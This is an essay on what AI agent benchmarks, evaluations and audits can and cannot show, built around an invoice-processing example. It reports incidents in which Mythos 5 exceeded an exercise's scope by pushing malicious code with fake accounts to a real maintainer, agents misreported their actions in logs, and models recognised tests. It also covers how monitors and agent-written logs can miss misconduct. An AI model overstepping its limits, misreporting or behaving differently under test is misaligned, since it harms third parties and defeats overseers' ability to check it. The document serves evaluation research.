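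The evidence on simulated users is stronger. In an experiment that Caban cites, an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The simulated customers were also worse stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

Caban gives values of V₁ and V₂ for five benchmark configurations but does not calculate a total for any of them, because V₃, the quality of the judging, is missing. Judging quality is normally measured by comparing raters, and most of these benchmarks have only one, a fixed rule such as "the database matches the expected state". A fixed rule always agrees with itself, even when it is wrong: one that looks for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital of France" every time. In another study that Caban cites,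 a scoring rule of this type agreed with human raters barely more often than chance (0.049 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while two humans reached 0.835 with each other.

Declining to calculate was right, because a made-up value for V₃ would have produced a precise-looking total that nobody could defend. The finance director would learn more from a list of the known flaws, with the direction and size of each, than from any single discount applied to the 92%.

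### Average success and repeated success

Even a valid benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and each run is independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. But an agent can also average 90% by succeeding every time on nine out of ten invoices and failing every time on the other one.

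| | Fails one run in ten on every invoice | Always fails on the same tenth of invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Invoices it gets right at least once in eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Invoices it gets right all eight times | 43% | 90% |

The second row of figures shows what the agent can do at its best, and the third shows what a customer can count on. The two agents have the same average but need different precautions. If an agent always fails on the same invoices, such as handwritten ones, the company can send those to a clerk. If its failures are random, no rule can identify them in advance, so the company has to check every invoice or accept the losses.

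Some evaluators now report the share of questions an agent answers correctly on every attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got any of the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the all-attempts score or the average, so a buyer needs to know which one she is reading and how many attempts it is based on.

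### How far a ranking carries

Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. IBTimes UK reported that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI had run the two models at different effort settings, which control how much computation a model uses before it answers. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test and could explain part of the gap.

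Changing the effort setting alone can change how models rank. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led testing company Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum effort setting but tied with its rivals one step lower. The invoice agent's vendor may likewise have obtained its 92% score at a setting too slow or expensive for everyday use.

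A high rank on one test may also be a poor predictor of performance on another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes ActiveVision, a set of 85 visual problems such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, all from mid-2026 or earlier, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was then strong on reasoning and coding leaderboards, scored 3.5%. Newer models may do much better, but a buyer who relied on the leaderboards in July 2026 would have badly misjudged those models on this kind of work. A buyer needs results from a test that includes the tasks the agent will do, such as following a line across a crumpled delivery note.

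It is harder to establish whether a high score predicts satisfied users. Thezvi reported mostly negative feedback on Astra despite its high scores, and described it as good at what an automated grader rewards but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of other people's reactions, and nobody controlled which tasks they tried. The account still fits the problem with outcome validity, since training a model against automated graders produces whatever behavior the graders reward.

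### Scores for safety

An agent can also do well on a benchmark that claims to measure safety because it is too bad at its job to cause harm. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea encountered this problem in a joint test, published in June 2026 as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues). They gave three agents 12 office tasks in which nobody attacks the agent, but it comes across confidential information. In one task, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and circulates notes from the previous meeting, which mention that its own side is thinking of suing.

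Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran every agent ten times on every task. A language model then judged each run against yes-or-no criteria written for that task. Some criteria covered correctness, such as whether the right people got the invitation, and others covered safety, such as whether the outsiders got the internal notes.

Correctness and safety results often diverged. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the three agents met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third agent was safe every time and slightly less correct. A benchmark that measured only task success would have ranked the third agent below the other two, which is the wrong order for any company that needs to keep information confidential.

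The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with safety when it never reached the step where it could have caused harm. For example, an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore left a safety criterion out of the score when the agent had not reached the relevant step, and reported how often this happened. For one agent, on the tasks Korea designed, run in Korea's environment, 19.1% of the safety criteria were left out. That agent's safety score of 80.2% covers only the remaining criteria, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

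Agents also failed many runs despite high scores on individual criteria. On the Korean tasks in Singapore's environment, the best agent met 93.5% of the correctness criteria and 92.7% of the safety criteria, but only 36.4% of its completed runs met all of them. As with repeated success, small failure rates compound. About 13 criteria applied to each run, and 0.93¹³ is about 39%. Across both institutes and all three agents, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%. If the invoice agent's 92% counts criteria instead of whole invoices, it may have processed far fewer than 92% of the invoices without a mistake.

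The two institutes also got different results from the same agents. On the Singaporean tasks, 58.3% of the strongest agent's runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore's environment, compared with 35.0% in Korea's. The tasks, criteria and judging model were the same, so the gap comes from chance and from the software each institute built around them. With 60 runs in each environment, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide. A second laboratory that repeats a vendor's test may therefore get a different score even if both worked carefully.

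Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and found agents whose reports contradicted their actions. One sent a customer the internal risk flags on his account, then recorded that it had not revealed them. Another said a flight payment had gone through, although no confirmation had appeared, and added the flights to the user's calendar. In a few runs, an agent also remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which raises the question of whether agents behave differently when they notice this.

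Results like these suggest that evaluators should test each property separately and say exactly what a vendor can claim after passing. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, attempt this for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. Their prototype ties each level of testing to a statement about an agent and one specific task.

| Level | What a pass would allow someone to say |
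|---|---|
| R0, research grade | The agent may be able to do the task |
| R1, capable | It can do the task |
| R2, bounded | It will not act outside its intended tasks |
| R3, confidential | It will not reveal confidential information |
| R3, controlled | The user can control it |
| R3, robust | It can handle more difficult situations |
| R4, secure | Attackers can neither misuse nor compromise it |
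| R5, reliable | It behaves in a consistent, ethical and helpful way |

An agent has to pass one level before anyone tests it at the next, so no one spends money on security tests for agents that cannot do the work. Existing research benchmarks count only towards R0. In a fictional example from McGregor and colleagues, a developer tunes an agent on a public stock-keeping benchmark, and the agent does well on it but then fails an independent test of the same job. When they published the prototype in December 2025, they had moved no task beyond R0 and knew of no agent benchmark rigorous enough for a higher level. On this scale, a vendor whose agent scored 92% on an ordinary benchmark could say only that the agent *may* be able to process invoices.

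McGregor and colleagues also argue that research benchmarks are safe evidence that an agent lacks an ability, but weak evidence that it has one. That holds only if the tasks work. On OSWorld's broken Chrome tasks, a low score reflected the state of some websites. The statements at the higher levels are absolute, which is more than a test can establish. As the calculations for clean records showed, a test in which the agent leaks nothing puts an upper limit on how often it leaks, but doesn't establish that it "will not reveal confidential information".

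### What a sound score supports

Suppose the invoice benchmark's tasks require the right ability, a pass means the agent completed the task, and the designers have removed the shortcuts. The score still doesn't establish that the agent is correct or safe, but it is good evidence for some narrower claims.

Benchmark scores can show that one agent does better than another on the benchmark's tasks, provided that both had the same tasks, settings and number of attempts, and that the lead is large enough. Say two agents score 92% and 90% on the same 100 invoices and differ on 12 of them, with the first agent right on seven and the second on five. If the agents were equally good, the first would still be right on at least seven of those 12 about 39% of the time, so a two-point lead is little reason to choose it, though a 20-point lead would be a reason.

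A benchmark can also show that an update has made an agent worse. Even a flawed test is useful for this, because a task that is broken for the old version is normally broken for the new one, so the error cancels out. If version 2.4 of the invoice agent passed 40 credit notes in a row and version 2.5 fails 15 of the same 40, something has gone wrong, whatever the overall score. The test environment has to stay the same, or failures caused by a redesigned website will look like a decline in the agent. A rise in the score needs more checking than a fall, because the new version may have found a shortcut that the old one missed.

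A benchmark score, like any test result, is strongest as evidence against a claim, once someone has confirmed that the failed task was fair and the answer key was right. If the vendor claims in its brochure that the agent handles every invoice correctly, its own figure of 92% means the agent failed on 8% of the test, and the finance director can ask to see those invoices.

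## Does an agent that passed its tests behave the same way in use?

Even if the invoice benchmark was sound and the auditors worked carefully in June, the agent may behave differently in December. Someone may have changed it, it may encounter conditions that the tests left out, or its model may have detected the tests and behaved better in them than it does at work.

### When the agent changes

Configuration drift happens when a running system gradually departs from the set-up that somebody examined and approved. It often comes from reasonable decisions. In July, the company gives the invoice agent a tool for editing the supplier file, to save the clerks some typing. In September, as a backlog grows, a manager adds an instruction not to delay regular suppliers over small discrepancies. In October, the vendor swaps the model for a newer one that reads scans better. In November, an administrator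 relaxes a filter that rejects attachments with hidden text, because one supplier's software puts hidden text in genuine invoices.

Each change weakens part of the June evidence. The auditors examined an agent that could read the supplier file but not edit it. Now a fraudster might use a doctored invoice to get the agent to enter the fraudster's account number in the file, and any check against the file would then miss the fraud. The new instruction leaves the model to decide which discrepancies are small. Nobody has tested how the new model responds to hostile text, and the relaxed filter lets more of it in. Three of the four changes happened in the company's own settings, so the vendor's version number may still match the one in the audit report.

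Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap lasted eleven months, which works out to about 400,000 unfiltered exchanges a day. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the harm its models could cause, and downgraded a verdict it had given itself in February. A commentary on the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

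A test result for the underlying model may not describe the agent, even on the day of release. In its published test results for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems by updating the instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, and was still working on a fix in training. A company that builds an agent on the same model writes its own instructions, so it doesn't get the claude.ai fix. Testing a model alone can also make the finished product look worse than it is. Anthropic reported that added safeguards for Opus 4.8 closed a gap between models in practice, so the difference would have appeared in tests of the models alone but not in the finished product.

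The invoice agent's vendor might truthfully advertise that its model has the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads). Anthropic reported such a result for Mythos 5. But the benchmark could not have tested the model with this vendor's payment tool, this company's instructions or the filter that somebody relaxed in November.

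### When the setting changes

An agent's inputs can also change while the agent stays the same. If the company buys a German subsidiary, invoices start to arrive with totals such as "€1.840,00" (1,840 euros), and an agent that had handled only British invoices might read this as €1.84.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly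 off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided to go ahead because users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their reactions with other users'.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

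Part of the explanation is that people used ChatGPT in ways the tests did not represent. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started asking it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term feedback can miss harm that builds up, since a user may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them.

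The A/B test took place among real ChatGPT users, so the setting does not explain everything. The test was weak because it partly measured whether people liked the model. Users tend to approve of agreeable answers, and OpenAI had already trained the model to win their approval by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals.

A small trial can also miss rare harms. OpenAI did not say how many people took part, but suppose there were 10,000. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would have a 90% chance of not occurring in the trial, but it would affect about 5,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

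### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model might recognise a test from an invoice whose supplier is called "Example Ltd", or from an inbox that contains only neatly labelled invoices. This doesn't weaken the evidence if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test, but it is difficult to find out whether it does.

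Evaluators can check in several ways whether a model suspects it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and evaluators can count how often it mentions a test. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, or use software that translates the model's internal activity into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task involving sponsored content in which this software found signs that the model thought it was being tested, although the model's output gave no hint of this.

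The methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured awareness in simulated tasks designed to test whether models would stay within their instructions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the task's purpose, it identified the task as one 45% of the time.

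Neither figure reliably estimates how often the model recognised the test while working. The model may have recognised the test without writing so, and Anthropic cautions on its research blog that the absence of any remark about a test is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. The later question may also have prompted a suspicion that the model did not have before, and translations of internal activity can be wrong. Even a perfect measurement of awareness would not show whether awareness changed the model's behaviour. To find that out, evaluators would have to vary the clues that suggest a test in otherwise identical tasks.

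Suppose the invoice agent recognises the test in a share r of its runs and never misbehaves in those. Its failure rate in the test is then (1 − r) times its failure rate at work, so the assessor has to divide the limit from the clean-record formula by (1 − r). After 300 clean runs, the limit on the failure rate at work is 1% if the agent never recognises the test, 1.8% if it does so in 45% of runs, and about 10% if it does so in 90%. If it recognises every test, a clean record sets no limit.

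Models can also mistake real surroundings for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet.

### The UK test of July 2026

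In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

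The model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If it had only been misinformed, better information should have stopped it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's progress from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays, the model continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the websites it visited. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

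With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it prepared or attempted the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. By the same reasoning as for clean records, 25 out of 25 rules out a rate below about 89% at 95% confidence. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. These rates apply to a model that was already about to attack, so they do not measure how often it would reach that point from a fresh start.

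When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for answering no. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but this is just as consistent with a human programmer who uses one. In some answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although the model itself came out in June 2026. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task.

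Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since just three models showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and actions when asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, an assessor who asks the invoice agent whether it may pay €6,000 without approval, and gets the right answer, has learned little about what it will do after several hours of failing to clear a backlog.

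The researchers then gave eight models 100 new simulated exercises, several times each, to see whether the problem went beyond one incident.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
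| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In tests before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In these exercises, Mythos 5 attempted the attack more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model hit the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs.

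The two zeros also mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for holding back, but its 300 runs were three attempts at each exercise. Those runs support an upper limit of 1% on its attack rate if the attempts were independent, and a weaker limit of about 3% if all three attempts at an exercise always turned out the same way.

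Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the exercises as tests of their conduct far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as intended and respects its limits). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. The published rates cannot separate these explanations, because each newer model differs from Mythos 5 in both training and test awareness.

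GPT-6 Astra poses the reverse problem, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. That advice is sensible because Mythos 5 had said the same about a real person. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

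In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original episode, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). It also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily confined to cyber incidents (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). These rates don't apply directly to a product on sale, because the tests ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models.

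Even before these investigations, that summer's incidents had led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The evaluator METR later accepted the new rating with reservations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had also become less confident in another low rating, for the risk from automated AI research, because its models had reached the top of its best tests and the scores were no longer very informative. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but credited the company for making them.

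### Narrowing the gap

The obvious way to reduce evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, to see whether they would sabotage its work. UK AISI noted that the method could miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. Realistic tests can also affect people outside them. In the July test, the model reached a real maintainer through its access to the real internet. AISI no longer allows such access by default in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but may make them easier for models to recognise as tests.

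The finance director's company could run a realistic test at little risk by letting the agent process its real invoices while a clerk makes the payments. The agent could not tell from the invoices that it was being tested, although it might notice that the bank never confirms a payment. A month of this would show how the agent handles ordinary work, but might not include any attempts at fraud.

Monitoring an agent in use can catch what the tests missed. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, it set aside 24 hours to test the model's conduct. *Section 4a*, another summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, reports that the tests found no coherent harmful goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. By contrast, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told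 Scientific American that the common failure in the test incidents of 2026 was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

A monitor that relies on the agent's own account of its actions can be misled by that account. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. A similar check on the invoice agent would compare the bank's ledger with the approval log every day, without relying on what the agent says about its payments.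 This would catch an unapproved payment of €6,000, though probably after the money had gone, and it would miss fraud below the approval limit.

Staged release limits the number of people a failure can reach before someone notices it. If OpenAI had first given the GPT-4o update to 1% of its weekly users for a few days, 5 million people would have been exposed instead of up to 500 million. After the rollback, the company said it would sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good. The second change matters more for a failure like this one, because a trial that measured only users' approval could have passed the same model. Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. The invoice agent could start with 20 suppliers, but a supplier whose payment went to the wrong account may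 not complain for two months.

Repeating the tests after each change addresses configuration drift, but only if somebody tells the assessor about the change. The vendor may not announce a new model, and few administrators would think of a relaxed filter as a new version. The risk of unreported changes is one argument for expiry dates on registry entries. The tests also need to cover the changes in combination. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made it sycophantic. The invoice agent has 16 possible configurations, because each of four changes can be present or absent. Testing each change on its own would not cover the configuration running in December.

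A full audit after every change would cost too much for most companies. The director could instead have her staff rerun a fixed set of ordinary and hostile invoices after any change to the agent, and pay for a new audit when the model, the tools or the permissions change. The hostile invoices would need replacing regularly, because a set that the vendor has seen may end up in the next model's training data.

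## What can an audit report conclude?

Financial auditors end their reports in one of two standard forms, so readers can tell how much work supports the conclusion. ISAE 3000, the international standard for auditing anything other than past financial accounts, calls the two levels reasonable assurance and limited assurance.

For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They then give a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the agent's payments complied with the approval rule in all material respects". The opinion provides a high level of confidence, but not certainty. For limited assurance, auditors do less work, often relying on interviews and comparisons of totals, and write only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the payments broke the rule. The standard requires enough work to make this statement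 meaningful, but the level of assurance can still vary widely.

Suppose the company made 2,000 payments above €5,000 last quarter, ten of them without approval. An auditor who checks 60 payments at random has a 74% chance of missing all ten, and could then truthfully write that nothing had come to her attention. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to check about 520. The phrase "in all material respects" also allows for errors too small to affect readers' decisions, so she might give even a positive opinion despite ten unapproved payments. If even one unapproved payment matters to the finance director, she has to ask for a check of all 2,000.

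### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for audits of frontier AI companies, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditors accept without checking.

| Level | What the auditors do | Feasible in January 2026? | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Yes, as the peak of current practice | That the company's information is wrong, or that the danger lies elsewhere in the company |
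| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | That the company has deceived them |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and cover all the relevant systems, processes and risks | No | That a serious deception has survived their checks |
| AAL-4 | Do enough to exclude any deception large enough to matter | No | Flaws that nobody at the company knows about |

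For the invoice agent, an auditor working at the lowest level might read the vendor's description of the payment limit and try the agent in a demonstration account. At a higher level, she would export the settings from the live system herself, read the history of changes and interview the administrators separately. This takes longer because she has to collect evidence she would otherwise accept from the vendor, but the extra time would add little without the extra access.

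Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more access for higher levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors would see the model's internals, training records and the company's decisions about computing power. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria and measurements, because a company that picks the tests can leave out the ones it expects to fail. The company would still get a chance to correct factual errors before publication.

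A high assurance level means that the evidence is strong, but the evidence may support an unfavorable conclusion. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards do not work.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

An auditor can do excellent work but mistakenly treat part of a system as if it were the whole. These abstraction errors take several forms.

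Portfolio blindness means judging one system while overlooking the others that an organisation runs. Suppose the company uses the invoice agent in 20 subsidiaries and caps its unapproved payments at €50,000 a day in each. An audit of one subsidiary would correctly put the largest daily loss there at €50,000. But all 20 agents use the same model, so a fraudulent invoice layout that gets past one can get past them all, and the company could lose up to €1 million a day. For AI developers, the overlooked system may be one they have never released. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a model can still cause harm, for instance through its use inside the company, and they want audits to cover the organisation's computing hardware and governance as well as its products.

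A boundary mismatch occurs when the auditor examines one set of components and the harm comes from outside it. The auditors might examine the invoice agent and its payment gate but exclude the company's password system as someone else's responsibility. Anyone who can reset an administrator's password can then raise the payment cap, even though the audit report contains no errors.

Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the company buys another agent, which reads emails from new suppliers and adds them to the supplier file. Its auditor finds that it cannot lose the company money, because it cannot pay anyone. The invoice agent's auditor finds that it cannot pay strangers, because it pays only suppliers in the file. But a fraudster can email the new agent, get added to the file, and then send an invoice. Both auditors were right about the agent they examined, but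 each relied on a condition that the other agent removed. Readers could not learn this from either report unless it stated the condition, such as "provided that only staff can add suppliers".

### Claims that records can settle

An auditor can avoid many of these difficulties by testing a narrower claim. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it fixes its policy, its scope, the records with their writers, and the decision rule in advance. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met the policy:

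- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the records show that the auditor has seen every action in the period, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable*: a record needed for either verdict is missing. The auditor names it.

Zhao illustrates these with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao turns this into a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission before the email goes out, and the permission must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient. Three separate systems keep logs: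 the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email passes through.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. The configuration contains no record of the emails sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine from it whether the claim is true.

She then receives the logs and looks up one email. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later to the approved recipient, with a matching attachment. This email complied with P-7. She can't settle the claim about March until she has matched all the other emails.

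Another email went to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no permission for that email. This contradicts the claim, however many other emails were compliant. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but a click that the agent itself recorded is not the permission that P-7 requires.

For a third email, the agent's log records no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The permission may never have existed, or the firm may have lost the only record of it. The auditor therefore cannot report a violation. She classifies the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

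Finally, the agent's log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The log has a valid digital signature. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth email by a route it did not log, or its log entry disappeared, or a person used the account. The records do not show who sent it, so this email is undecidable too.

The fourth email illustrates the most important limit on an audit of an agent. In one version of March, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Zhao uses this argument to prove that records written only by an agent and its operators can never support a claim that the agent committed no violation, if they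 could have left one out. A signature does not help, because it protects the entries in the log and cannot reveal one that was never written. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in logs kept by an agent's own software. A tampering check on those logs caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

An auditor can use the bank's records as outside evidence to test the claim that the invoice agent sent no unapproved payment above €5,000 between July and September. The auditor can list every payment above €5,000 and look for an earlier approval of that payee and amount in a log the agent cannot edit. One payment without an approval contradicts the claim. Finding an approval for every payment supports it, because a finished quarter contains a limited number of payments and the auditor can check them all.

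Even complete records leave some questions open, as Zhao shows for several claims that operators commonly make.

| Claim | What could settle it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison, in both directions, with a record the agent does not write | Whether an action avoided both records |
| "A person approves every transmission" | Permissions from a separate server, covering each action's details | What the person understood when approving |
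| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, checked against those records | Whether it kept rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures checked against a copy that another party holds, plus an outside record | Events that no other record covers |

An evaluation score can also become part of an auditable claim, though a narrower one than a vendor might want. Zhao's example is CatchBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, which scores methods for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. On a scale from 0 to 1, a set of rules scored 0.654, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. The benchmark draws its 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, and the rules beat the flag-everything method on only four of them. They did best on one source, at 0.961, but a rule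 that looked only at the order of items in the configuration scored 1 there, so the high score reflected how the data had been assembled. These results support the claim that the rules did better than a trivial method on four named sources, but they don't establish how well the rules would work at a new company.

The claim "Our agent is safe" names no policy, period or records, so an auditor cannot test it. Suppose she finds a €6,000 payment that nobody approved. The vendor can reply that the agent is still safe, because it never said that such a payment would make the agent unsafe. Since no ledger entry could contradict the claim, the ledger cannot support it either.

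Zhao has not tested the method. Professional auditors have to deal with sampling and decide which errors are large enough to matter, and the method's verdicts leave out both. The verdicts also cover an agent's past actions, but the director wants to know how it will behave in the future.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe. It breaks that broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a proof or a record.

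For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that it will lose the company no more than €50,000 a day next year through unapproved payments. This would follow from three smaller claims: the payment gate enforces the cap, every payment passes through the gate, and nobody can raise the cap without the director's signature. An engineer can prove that the gate enforces the cap. An auditor can compare last year's bank records with the gate's log and read the list of people with administrator rights. But she still has to judge whether those rights will stay the same next year and whether the three claims cover every way the company could lose more, because the records can't settle either question.

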